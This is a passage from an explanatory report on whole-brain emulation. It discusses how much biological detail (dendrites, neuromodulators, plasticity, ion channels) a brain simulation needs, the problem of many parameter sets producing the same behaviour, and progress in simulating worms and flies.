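| Detailed rat neuron with NMDA receptors | Seven layers, each with 128 channels | 0.991 |

NMDA receptors, which many excitatory synapses have, account for most of the difference between the last two rows. They let more current through when the membrane around them is already excited, so the effect of an input depends on which neighbouring synapses have been active in the last tens of milliseconds. A unit that adds up its inputs regardless of their position can't represent this.

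The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the Jerusalem brain research centre where the team worked, equates this to about 600 to 900 artificial point neurons for one cortical neuron. A human neuron may need more. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size imitate a model of a human neuron less accurately than a model of a rat neuron, partly because the human cell has larger and more branched dendrites.

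But the size of the network is only an upper limit on the complexity of the neuron, as Beniaguev and colleagues point out, because a better design might do the same job with a smaller network. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters and that performance had almost stopped improving at four layers. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) matched the same data about as well with a model of 53,000 parameters. Their model has a set of internal values that fade at different rates, loosely like the voltages and chemical concentrations in a cell, and a small network that combines the inputs with these values. A version that first added up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a branch of a dendrite might, needed only about 8,000 parameters.

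The smaller model still had to be more complicated than a point neuron. Spieler and colleagues found that it needed between 10 and 20 internal values, and that its accuracy fell sharply when they simplified how it combined inputs. Their result counts against the simplest level 4 models, but it also suggests that a neuron has some scale separation inside it. The detailed simulation solves thousands of equations, and a model with a few thousand parameters was enough to reproduce what it does. But they needed the detailed simulation to train the smaller model. A finished emulation may only have to run a coarse model, even if researchers must build a much finer one to obtain it.

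Both groups imitated a computer model of a neuron, not a recorded cell. The model's synapses had fixed strengths and it had no neuromodulators, so the results don't show whether changes in synaptic strength or neuromodulators matter. They also don't show how accurate an imitation has to be. A neuron that fires once or twice a second is silent for more than 99% of milliseconds. If its imitation wrongly fired in 0.2% of those, it would add about two spikes a second and at least double the neuron's activity. Finding out whether a network of such imitations would behave normally would require studying the network. According to ELSC's summary, researchers don't yet know which of these abilities the brain uses. If it uses few of them, simpler model neurons might be enough.

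### Signals that the wiring leaves out

Neuromodulators are a stronger reason to think that a simulation needs more than wiring and simple neurons. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022) reviews some of the evidence, drawing on work by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder. In the roundworm, every neuron and synapse is subject to neuromodulation. Neuromodulators can switch a neuron from firing steadily to firing in bursts, and they can activate or silence a whole circuit. The same wiring can therefore produce different behaviour depending on which neuromodulators are present, and a connectome doesn't record this.

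A model doesn't necessarily need all the chemistry to include these effects. Level 5 already includes the state of modulation. A modeller could represent each modulator by its concentration in each region, with a rule for how it changes each type of cell, and ignore the reactions in between. That would work unless the effect also depends on the cell's recent chemical history, as it may with the slow receptors that worry Byrnes. In either case, somebody has to measure what each modulator does, and Zanichelli and colleagues count validated optical sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the more than 200 known modulators.

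Gap junctions, which join some neurons directly so that current flows between them, also tend to be missing from wiring maps. They are about 2 nanometres wide, while researchers who map synapses typically aim for a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. Adding gap junctions to a simulation would require better scans or separate chemical labels, but not a more detailed model, since even a network of point neurons can include electrical connections.

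There is less evidence on glial cells. They influence neurons, but that doesn't show that a model has to include them individually. Because they act slowly, a model that runs for only a second or so might hold them constant. In a model that runs for hours, holding them constant could remove something important, such as the daily rhythm that astrocytes help to control.

### How much error a brain can tolerate

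Brains also tolerate a lot of noise and cell loss. Synapses often fail to release their neurotransmitter when a spike arrives, apparently at random, yet people still think well. The number of neurons in most brain areas declines over a lifetime, as Zanichelli and colleagues mention, usually without an abrupt loss of ability. Many people who lose speech or movement after a stroke regain some of it, although the dead cells don't return.

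The noise is good evidence that a simulation doesn't need the finest levels of detail. If a synapse fails at random, a model that gets the probability of failure right can ignore the motion of the molecules that caused a particular failure. The loss of cells suggests that many behaviours don't depend on any one neuron. But Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed. That is a reason to model individual neurons, but it doesn't show that a simulation needs anything smaller.

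How much comfort a modeller can take from this depends on the kind of error. Suppose that a neuron adds up 10,000 active synapses of equal strength, and the model gets each strength wrong by about 20%. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the error in the total is only about

20% ÷ √10,000 = 0.2%

Random errors in the strengths of a model's synapses tend to cancel when their effects are added up, but if every synapse is 20% too strong, the total is also 20% too high. Noise and the gradual death of scattered cells resemble random errors. Choosing too coarse a level of detail is more like making every synapse too strong, because a model that omits NMDA receptors omits them from every cell that has them. A brain's tolerance of random damage, like its tolerance of drugs, is therefore little evidence of how much detail a simulation can leave out.

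Recovery from injury is even less direct evidence, because it takes weeks or months and depends on the surviving parts of the brain changing their connections. It does suggest that different wiring can sometimes produce the same behaviour, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to simulate a typical human brain rather than a particular person's. But a model could recover in the same way only if it included the mechanisms of recovery, most of which are forms of plasticity.

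### Fast activity and slow change

Spikes last about a millisecond, and the activity patterns involved in recognising a face or catching a ball develop over fractions of a second to a few seconds. Plasticity takes minutes to months, and some memories last for decades. A modeller simulating a short enough period can therefore treat the lasting properties of synapses as constants.

The two neurons that take turns show how this approximation can fail. Suppose that long use raises the real pair's limit on the difference in fatigue from 4 to 5 after 1,000 steps. A copy with a fixed limit matches the real pair exactly for those 1,000 steps, so a test of that length would reveal no error. After that, the real turns last six steps while the copied ones still last five, and within another 30 steps the copy spends a whole turn firing the wrong neuron.

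A human brain model with fixed synapses might recognise objects or finish a sentence, because these abilities depend mainly on connections the person already had. It could keep something in mind while neurons remained active, but would retain no trace of it once the activity faded. People with severe amnesia can hold a conversation and then forget it within minutes, but they can still learn new skills by practice, which this model could not. Real neurons also adjust their excitability when they are too active or too quiet. Without such adjustments, a model would not correct an imbalance that a brain would correct within days.

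On the roadmap's scale of success, a model with fixed synapses might therefore qualify as a functional brain emulation, but not as a species-generic one, which must be able to learn as people do. Zanichelli and colleagues also grade models by how long they can keep learning, from not at all to seconds, days and then years.

Adding plasticity is risky because small errors in a learning rule can accumulate. If a faulty rule made a synapse 0.1% too strong every hour and nothing opposed it, the synapse would be about 2.4% too strong after a day and more than 6,000 times too strong after a year. Real brains have limits that prevent this, and the model would need them too. A scan can't supply the learning rules directly because it shows the brain at only one moment. Researchers have to watch living synapses change, but Zanichelli and colleagues think the field still largely can't track how neurons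 change shape reliably.

### A minimal brain emulation

To separate emulations from simulations in practice, the 2025 report defines a "minimal brain emulation". Its website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), states the criteria. The model must:

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses
- represent the diversity of cell types
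- use at least point neurons
- run at the timescale of neuronal spiking

(The website sets the threshold for "whole brain" at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, stricter than the 90% of neurons given earlier.)

This is roughly the roadmap's level 4, the coarse end of the range most workshop participants favoured. The list doesn't mention plasticity, neuromodulators or glia, so a model that never learns could qualify. The fly model behind Eon's announcement may fail the requirement for diverse cell types, because its neurons are electrically identical.

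The definition is useful for ruling out models with invented wiring, such as a large network with random connections, but it doesn't imply that point neurons are enough. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a model can meet the minimum without being accurate. They treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, which researchers have to measure by comparing the model's predictions with the real brain.

### Mandelbaum's objection and Hanson's reply

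Mandelbaum argues that a copy of the connectome alone would leave out much of the mind, possibly including consciousness and motivation. Part of his case about motivation is that drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the connectome, and that hormones such as testosterone also affect behaviour. If these states depend on something outside the wiring, a copy of the wiring won't reproduce them. He asks whether a connectome could duplicate an energetic person if the copy turned out to be sluggish.

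His argument about consciousness depends on which theory of it is true. Some theories say that a mental state is conscious because of what it does. One says that a state becomes conscious when another thought represents it, and another says that this happens when the state's content is available to many processes, such as speech and reasoning. A computer could reproduce either of these. The biological theory says that consciousness depends on the particular machinery of neurons, perhaps on how they convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If the biological theory is true, a program that reproduced only the wiring would not be conscious.

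The philosopher Ned Block defends the biological theory with experiments on what people can report. Subjects briefly see three rows of four letters. If a signal then points to one row, they can name three or four of its letters, whichever row it is. Without the signal, they can name only three or four letters from the whole display. Block concludes that they consciously saw all twelve but had access to only a few, so being conscious of something can't be the same as having it available for report. Other philosophers dispute this reading. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory remains a serious possibility.

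He then argues that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation that felt nothing might have no desires. Without desires it might not even have beliefs, since part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with desires to produce action. People could not then motivate emulations to work the way they motivate each other. Emulations would be what he calls "giant calculators" that nobody understood or knew how to control.

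In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, Hanson replies that two of these claims are true but old and the third is false. He agrees that nobody knows which physical systems are conscious, and says everyone who discusses emulation already accepts that finer detail would make it harder. Most of them never expected the pattern of connections to be enough, he says. But he rejects the idea that an unconscious emulation would be useless. An emulation by definition gives the same outputs as the original brain for the same inputs, so it would respond to training, instructions and pay as the person would have. Employers today neither know nor need to know whether their workers' motivations are real in a philosopher's sense.

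A commenter, a former student of Mandelbaum's, objected that Hanson had attacked a straw man. Mandelbaum was discussing a copy of the connectome alone, which could differ from the original in behaviour as well as in feeling, as the sloth example shows. The commenter also complained that the reply ignored the argument from the letters, though he thought Mandelbaum's argument probably fails.

The commenter is right that Hanson and Mandelbaum were discussing different things. Hanson assumes that an emulation already behaves like the person, but Mandelbaum questions whether a connectome is enough to achieve that. Mandelbaum has the better case on that narrower question, since drugs, hormones and the evidence from the worm all show that behaviour depends on more than wiring. But the remedy is to add modulators and hormones to the model, and most people at the 2007 workshop already expected to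 need more than a wiring diagram.

Mandelbaum's further claim that a model without feelings would not act is less convincing. If a model includes the chemistry of hunger and the circuits it affects, those circuits will drive the model to look for food and eat when the simulated body runs short, whether or not it feels hungry or we call this a desire. Mandelbaum also says that a need for finer detail would conflict with the idea that a brain can be emulated without a total understanding of it. Finer detail would require far more data and computing, which might well make the project impractical, but the chemistry of each cell is still component knowledge.

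### Removing one detail at a time

An experiment, unlike arguments of this kind, could settle which level of detail is needed. Researchers would start with a detailed model of a small animal, after the model had passed tests comparing it with the living animal. They would then remove one detail at a time, rerunning the tests and restoring that detail before removing the next. If the model still passed without gap junctions, for instance, later models of that animal could leave them out. Beniaguev and colleagues did this with one simulated cell when they removed its NMDA receptors and found that a much smaller network could then imitate the cell.

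Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy that would make the experiment possible. Researchers would collect complete recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, and use the data to find out which details matter before trying to simulate a mammal's brain. The experiment can't be done yet because nobody has a validated model of even a worm.

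Researchers could test which details a simulation needs by removing them one at a time, but the model might then fail only because its other values were tuned with the missing detail present. They could refit those values, but the model might then pass the old tests by compensating in ways that fail in new situations. Refitting on one set of tests and judging the model on another would guard against this. Some mechanisms can also substitute for each other, so that an animal can manage without either one but not without both. Single removals would miss these cases, so researchers would also need to remove details in pairs, and ten details make 45 pairs.

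Which details seem unnecessary depends on how the simulation is tested. A model that only has to predict the next second of activity will seem to need no plasticity, and one whose tests never involve hunger or fear may seem to need few neuromodulators. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* calls for a minimum set of standardised tests. To show which details can be left out, that set would have to include tests of learning and changes of internal state.

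An answer for a worm would not necessarily hold for a person. Most worm neurons signal with graded changes in voltage instead of the spikes that mammalian neurons fire, and human neurons have far larger dendrites. If the same details proved unnecessary in worms, fish and flies, researchers would have some reason to leave them out of a mouse model, which they could then test in the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the first human emulations to include more detail than later ones, because their builders won't yet have learned what they can remove.

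## Whether a scan fixes how a circuit behaves

The chosen level of detail determines which quantities a model must contain, but modellers still have to find their values. A connectome supplies only some of them. It doesn't directly give the strength of a synapse, and the electron microscope images behind nearly all connectomes contain very little information about transmitters, receptors and ion channels. Modellers therefore often have to infer whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell, and they can learn almost nothing from the images about how readily a neuron fires.

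Modellers could try to fill these gaps by adjusting the unknown values until the model's activity matches a recording. But a great many sets of values often produce the same activity, so a match doesn't show that the values are correct.

### Why a matching output doesn't settle the values

A standard equation gives the current through a fully active synapse:

I = g × (V − E)

Here g is the strength of the synapse, V is the voltage of the receiving neuron, and E is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls that neuron. For example, one inhibitory synapse might have a strength of 30 nanosiemens and pull towards −70 millivolts, while another has a strength of 20 nanosiemens and pulls towards −80 millivolts.

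| Voltage of the receiving neuron | Current through the first synapse | Current through the second synapse |
|---|---|---|
| −50 millivolts | 600 picoamperes | 600 picoamperes |
| −60 millivolts | 300 picoamperes | 400 picoamperes |
| −70 millivolts | 0 | 200 picoamperes |

A researcher who measures the current only at −50 millivolts can't tell the two synapses apart, because one equation with two unknowns has infinitely many solutions. A second measurement at another voltage lets the researcher distinguish them.

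*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has far more adjustable properties than its output has independent features, so many different circuits can produce the same output.

### Twenty million versions of a lobster's stomach circuit

The best-known demonstration comes from the few neurons that drive a rhythm in a lobster's stomach. A group of pacemaker neurons fires a burst about every second and a half, which inhibits two kinds of follower neuron, LP and PY. When the inhibition ends, LP fires a rebound burst, followed by PY.

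Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, reduced this circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with different amounts of the various ion channels. They gave four of the synapses five possible strengths and the other three six, from zero to 100 nanosiemens, which is strong enough to hold the receiving neuron near E for as long as the input lasts. They then simulated every combination:

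(5 × 5 × 6) × (5<sup>4</sup> × 6<sup>3</sup>) = 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits

In 4,047,375 of these circuits, or 20%, the three neurons fired in the natural order. Prinz and colleagues then used recordings from 99 lobsters to measure 15 features of the real rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. Only 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, fell within the lobsters' range on all 15.

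These circuits had little else in common. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to 100 nanosiemens. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the working circuits and is also weak in real animals. Even among circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% on every feature, most synapses varied over the whole range.

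Some of the other simulations by Prinz and colleagues show the opposite problem. Circuits with identical synapses, down to the strength of each one, produced very different rhythms because their neurons had different ion channels. In one circuit, the LP neuron fired steadily while the other two neurons were silent. Even a scan that gave the exact strength of every synapse would not have revealed which of these rhythms a circuit produced.

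The experiment used simplified neurons, and a working model does not prove that any lobster is built that way. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether searching a database of models is an adequate way to find out how much real circuits vary. But there is also some biological evidence. Prinz and colleagues point out that the strength of a membrane current in the same identified neuron can vary severalfold between animals. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) found experimentally that synaptic interactions can make up for differences in excitability.

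The effect also appears beyond crustaceans and rhythms. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes models of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps keep similar experiences distinct. Four of the models had similar activity in their main cells and did this job about equally well, even though their connection strengths were very different and, in one of the four, an entire type of neuron never fired.

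### What the stomach circuit means for a copy

Someone copying a brain may not need to get any single value exactly right. If a lobster's stomach circuit can work with a synapse of either 3 or 100 nanosiemens, a modeller who measures the synapse as 10 instead of 12 probably hasn't ruined the model. This tolerance matters most for an emulation of a typical human, since any working combination of values might do.

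The values must still suit each other. Nearly 98% of the combinations failed the stricter test, so a modeller who picked values at random from the tested range would succeed about once in 45 attempts. The modeller also cannot safely fill gaps with averages from other animals. Suppose a circuit works only if the product of two strengths is 12. One animal has strengths of 2 and 6, another has 6 and 2, and both are healthy. Their average is 4 and 4, which gives a product of 16. Prinz and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging failed for a model of a single neuron.

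Two circuits that behave alike in normal conditions may stop doing so when something disturbs them, as the two synapses did when the voltage changed. Blocking the cells that are silent in that dentate gyrus model would change nothing there but might change another model a great deal. A synapse can also seem unnecessary until conditions change. Some of the working stomach circuits had synapses of zero strength, but Prinz and colleagues suggest that some of these circuits might have failed if their neurons had fired chaotically in isolation, because such synapses can keep chaotic neurons in rhythm.

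Modellers can use such disturbances to narrow the possibilities. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a network of rhythmic neurons, where the resulting shifts in timing reveal how strongly individual neurons are connected. But a few disturbances may not be enough. In later simulations of the stomach circuit, versions that kept working under simulated dopamine still differed widely in some of their values.

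*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes* examined 100 models of a stomach circuit that had different values but similar rhythms, and found that the rhythm was more robust to changes in synapses than to changes in the neurons' own ion channels. This suggests that researchers should measure ion channels first, but a wiring map contains hardly any information about them. It does show the number and size of synapses, which give at least a rough idea of their strength.

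### How many neurons researchers would have to record

Recordings can supply what the map lacks, but nobody can record every neuron in a large brain. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how far a few recordings would go. They used two artificial networks, a "teacher" that stood for a real circuit and a "student" that stood for a scientist's model of it. In a simple network of this kind, each neuron's activity r might follow the rule

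r<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = φ(k<sub>i</sub> × Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub>r<sub>j</sub>(t) + b<sub>i</sub>)

Neuron i adds up the activity of the neurons that connect to it, weighted by the connectome A. It multiplies the total by its gain k, adds its bias b, and passes the result through a fixed curve φ. The gain sets how strongly the neuron reacts, and the bias sets how active it is without input. The student had the teacher's connectome but not its gains and biases. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar recorded some of the teacher's neurons, adjusted the student until its copies of those neurons matched, and checked whether the remaining neurons matched too.

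In a network of 1,000 neurons, the connectome supplies the million entries of the connection matrix A but not the 2,000 gains and biases, which can still change what the network does. Beiran's talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that the connectome often doesn't determine the network's activity, even when the network must also perform a specific task.

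Recording a few neurons removed much of this ambiguity. The student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance when it had the connectome, but failed without it. The number of recordings it needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns the neurons share, rather than on the size of the network. For example, if 10,000 neurons all follow different mixtures of 20 patterns, the dimensionality is about 20. The theory also indicates which neurons are most useful to record. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar applied the method to networks built from two real connectomes, one of a movement circuit in fly larvae and one of the system that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

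This result is encouraging for anyone who can scan a whole brain but record only a fraction of it. However, the student had two advantages that a neuroscientist lacks: a correct connectome and the same kind of equation as the teacher. Some setting of its gains and biases was therefore certain to reproduce the teacher's behavior. If a real circuit depends on a modulator that the equation omits, adjusting gains and biases can't add it. The dimensionality of the activity also depends on what the animal is doing. A fly that keeps track of its heading needs few patterns of activity, but a person who talks, remembers and plans over several years presumably needs many more, and a short recording would contain only some of them.

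### Using a task in place of recordings

Modellers who know what a circuit is for can also narrow the possibilities without recording any neurons. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) did this for the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion.

Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of one type share the same electrical properties, and that ten synapses between two given types are exactly twice as strong as five. They inferred the sign of each connection from evidence about which transmitters and receptors the cells make. These assumptions left 734 unknown numbers. To find them, they trained the model on videos until a second, smaller network could use its activity to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed at which each part of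 the image is moving. The smaller network received only one instant of that activity at a time, so it couldn't detect motion on its own.

In their choice of task, Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that this circuit exists to detect motion. That assumption came from many years of experiments on how flies see, not from the scan.

They trained 50 versions from the same wiring and the same task, and compared the predictions of the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. For all 32 cell types whose preference for brightening or darkening was known, the typical prediction across the versions was right. The models also correctly predicted that the cells called T4 respond to moving bright edges and the cells called T5 to moving dark ones. To see which ingredients mattered, Lappalainen and colleagues repeated the work with some of them missing:

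| What the model had | Preference for light or dark | Sensitivity to direction of motion | Which direction a cell prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and the task | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, with random values instead of training | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| The task, the connections and their signs, but no synapse counts | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |

Knowing which cell types connect, but not how individual neurons connect, gave poor predictions even with the task. So did merging the 64 types into three broad ones.

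The 50 versions still didn't all agree. In one group, a cell called T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in a real fly. In a second group it preferred downward motion, and in a third it had no preference. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the first group and 5.316 for the second, a difference of less than half a percent. The second group had the fly's wiring and did the task almost as well as the first, but it got one of the circuit's best-known facts backwards. These two groups also differed in whether two of the cells that inhibit T4c preferred light or dark. Measuring T4c's preferred direction in one real fly would rule out the wrong group and also reveal the preferences of those two cells. This fits with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding about small numbers of recordings.

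Lappalainen and colleagues credit part of their success to sparse wiring, meaning that most neurons connect to only a few others. They tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. When each neuron had 10% of its possible connections, a model with the right wiring but unknown connection strengths predicted the original network's activity with a correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38, but it was above 0.9 if the model also had rough estimates of the strengths.

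Both sides of the dispute can use this experiment. The modellers did not need to know how the circuit detects motion, and their trained models largely reproduced the mechanism that experimenters had found. But the wiring alone was not enough, so the modellers also had to specify what the circuit does for the animal, which is the kind of knowledge Byrnes says a copyist needs. They could describe motion vision precisely enough to score a model on it, but nobody can yet do this for most of the human cortex. Even for the fly, the task was incomplete, because this part of its brain does more than detect motion.

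Harder tasks may not determine the missing values either. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks and found that more complex tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their connection strengths more different. No connectome restricted those networks, so the result may not fully apply to a model that has one.

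### Koene's black boxes

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the 2007 workshop and founded Carboncopies, thinks the field went wrong by treating these unknowns as secondary. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said that the 2008 document wasn't really a roadmap. He argued that it dealt almost entirely with collecting data about structure and did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from records of its inputs and outputs.

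The criticism is a little harsh, because Sandberg and Bostrom included a stage for translating images into working parts and recommended comparing models with real tissue. But that stage relies on software that can infer a synapse's behaviour from its appearance. Someone first has to discover how the two are related, and Koene is right that this is a research programme of its own.

Koene proposed treating a small piece of brain as a black box. Researchers would decide which signals entering and leaving the box matter, record them, and find a function that turns the inputs into the outputs. To model a whole brain, they would divide it into many small boxes, find the function for each, and map the connections between them. Koene wanted someone to demonstrate this on a little tissue first, preferably in the retina or a very small animal, because results for an arbitrarily chosen piece would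 be hard to check.

His example of a success is the work of Ted Berger, who built prostheses intended to replace part of the hippocampus. Berger's group used a Volterra expansion, a general formula for predicting an output y from the recent history of an input x:

y(t) = w<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>a</sub> w<sub>1</sub>(a) x(t−a) + Σ<sub>a,b</sub> w<sub>2</sub>(a,b) x(t−a) x(t−b) + …

The first sum gives each past moment its own effect on the output. The second adds effects that depend on pairs of moments, such as two spikes close together, and later terms do the same for larger groups. Researchers estimate the weights w from recordings without needing a theory of what the tissue is doing.

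The formula also shows why the boxes have to be small. If a box has one input and its output depends on the last 100 time steps, the first sum has 100 weights and the second has 5,050 distinct weights. With ten inputs, the second sum has more than 500,000. Few recordings are long enough to estimate that many weights, though modellers can reduce the number by assuming that the weights vary smoothly over time.

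Dividing the brain this way works only if the boxes interact through signals that somebody records. If we drew a box around one oxytocin cell and recorded only the signals at its synapses, we would miss the oxytocin that drifts in from its neighbours' dendrites, and the cell would seem to respond differently to the same input for no reason. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests, from an analysis of fly wiring, that small, largely independent groups of neurons account best for the brain's activity, so that stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. If experiments confirm this, these groups would be natural choices for the boxes.

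### Is a characterised box an understood one?

When asked whether emulation requires understanding the brain, Koene replied, "If we can make a good model of something, is that understanding?" He said biologists increasingly treat a good model as the measure of understanding, because living systems have so many parts.

He is right by the first of the two tests that Jonas and Kording discussed, which is whether a synthetic part could replace the circuit. A working hippocampal prosthesis would pass that test. The stricter test, from Marr and Poggio, requires explaining what problem the tissue solves and by what procedure, and a table of 5,000 weights explains neither. In this report's terms, identifying a box produces component knowledge, even when the component is a circuit rather than a cell.

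That answer mostly supports the copying view, since researchers can obtain a replacement part without the stricter kind of understanding. But to choose which signals to record, they must already judge what the part does. A fitted function is also reliable only for inputs like those used to fit it. If researchers fitted a function to a piece of hippocampus using recordings from a rat running through mazes, they would have little reason to trust it for a frightened or sleeping rat. To choose better inputs, they would need some idea of when the rat uses that tissue.

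The size of the box determines how closely the method resembles its rivals. It amounts to copying the brain part by part if each box is the size of a synapse, and becomes the training route if one box encloses the whole brain. That route has the problem that many different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Koene's small boxes are a compromise between having too many components to characterise and leaving too much ambiguity inside each one.

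### Labels and stimulation

One of the two main ways researchers measure what a plain scan leaves out is to attach molecular labels to the tissue. In expansion microscopy, they soak preserved tissue in a gel that swells, moving the tissue's parts far enough apart for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. Coloured labels can then mark particular proteins, such as receptors or ion channels. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this method has achieved a resolution of about 20 nanometres, enough to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex while keeping the labels. In worms, the tough outer skin often blocks the labels.

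Labels would be particularly useful for determining signs, which Lappalainen and colleagues found their model needed to predict whether cells prefer light or dark. They could also distinguish cell types and indicate how many channels of each kind a neuron has. But they don't directly measure behaviour. Researchers can convert an amount of protein into a strength or an excitability only if someone has measured both the protein and that property in the same kind of cell. The stomach circuit's neurons depend on the balance between several currents, so small errors in these conversions could add up and make a neuron fire in the wrong way.

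The other way is to stimulate neurons in a living animal and record the response. Optogenetics does this by giving neurons light-sensitive proteins, so that light can switch chosen cells on or off. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and his team activated neurons in a worm's head one after another while recording the others, to measure how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The measured signals often differed from those predicted from the wiring, because some travelled outside the synapses. This is a more serious problem than not knowing a synapse's strength, since a modeller who adjusted only the strengths of the mapped synapses would be using them to account for signals that never passed through them.

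Stimulating every neuron becomes impractical in larger brains, however. If each neuron needed 30 seconds, stimulating 125,000 fly neurons one at a time would take about six weeks, and a human brain would take more than 80,000 years. Researchers can use the connectome to choose the most informative neurons to stimulate, as *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes. For humans, they would still have to infer nearly all the values from preserved tissue, using rules learned in animals. The success of this strategy, which Zanichelli and colleagues recommend, depends on whether structure predicts function.

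### A result that would settle the question

Some evidence already points that way. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the fly's wiring to predict that six little-studied cell types respond to the orientation of lines and help the fly see shapes. Experimenters were to test these predictions afterwards, whereas Lappalainen and colleagues compared their model with existing results. If experiments confirm Seung's predictions, they will show that an expert can infer a cell type's role from its connections. But Seung also relied on a good deal of knowledge about how other visual systems work, and his predictions concern cell types, not the brain of one particular fly.

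A stronger test would use many individuals of a small species. Researchers would record and stimulate each animal's neurons, then preserve its brain and make a labelled scan. They would use most of the animals to learn a rule for converting anatomy and labels into connection strengths and neuron excitabilities. They would then apply the rule to the remaining animals' scans and, before looking at those animals' recordings, write down predictions of how each had responded, including to kinds of stimulation not used to learn the rule.

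The predictions should come close to the best possible score, which researchers could estimate by checking how well one recording of an animal predicts a second recording of the same one. Researchers should also compare each animal's model with one built from another animal's scan. Even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses, so the two models might perform differently even in worms. If the animal's own scan gave clearly better predictions, structure would predict the function of an individual brain, as an emulation of a particular person requires. If both scans did equally well and came close to the best possible score, the scan would have captured what is typical of the species, which might be enough for a generic emulation. If the predictions were good for ordinary activity but failed under new kinds of stimulation, the rule would have produced values that reproduce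 ordinary activity but differ from the animal's own, like those in most of the 452,516 stomach circuits.

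## What simulations of worms and flies have shown, and how they are tested

In 1986, researchers published the first wiring diagram of an animal's whole nervous system, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Forty years later, nobody has fully emulated the worm. Work on the fruit fly started much later but has in some ways gone further, since a model of nearly the whole fly brain now predicts which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. Work on these two animals is the closest thing to a practical test of the copying view, although neither case tests it cleanly.

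### The worm

The 1986 diagram took about 15 years to make. Zanichelli and colleagues count roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles in it. Its makers combined images of five animals, so it doesn't describe any one worm. Later maps of single worms show that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age and sex. The worms all crawl and find food anyway, so a typical worm evidently doesn't depend on one exact set of connections.

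OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm, from its ion channels to its movements. Its software joins a model of the nervous system to a simulated body. Few of the worm's ion channels had been recorded, so the modellers estimated the rest from related channels in other species. The model can produce basic crawling. In the version its developers described in 2018, the neurons drove the muscles but received no feedback from the body. The developers still hoped to add learning and the ability to follow a smell or seek a comfortable temperature.

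BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, closes that loop, so what the simulated worm senses changes as it moves. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, and a soft body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. When Zhao and colleagues removed its synapses and gap junctions, the pattern of neural activity broke down and the worm moved forward less well.

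Much of this came from fitting. They checked single-cell models against electrical recordings for only five neurons and assigned the others values based on their functional group. They then used software to adjust the properties of the synapses until the network reproduced recorded activity, without strictly requiring each synapse to match its known transmitter. The correlations between pairs of neurons had a mean squared error of 0.076, a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because they had fitted the network to such recordings, this error measures how well the fitting worked and is very little evidence of whether the synapses are right.

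No simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides, a large family of neuromodulators. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of them, and researchers have identified 461 pairs of peptide and receptor. Some act within seconds, so a modeller can't treat them all as a slowly changing background. Recordings are also incomplete. In one of the largest datasets, researchers followed about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 moving worms, taking fewer than two images a second.

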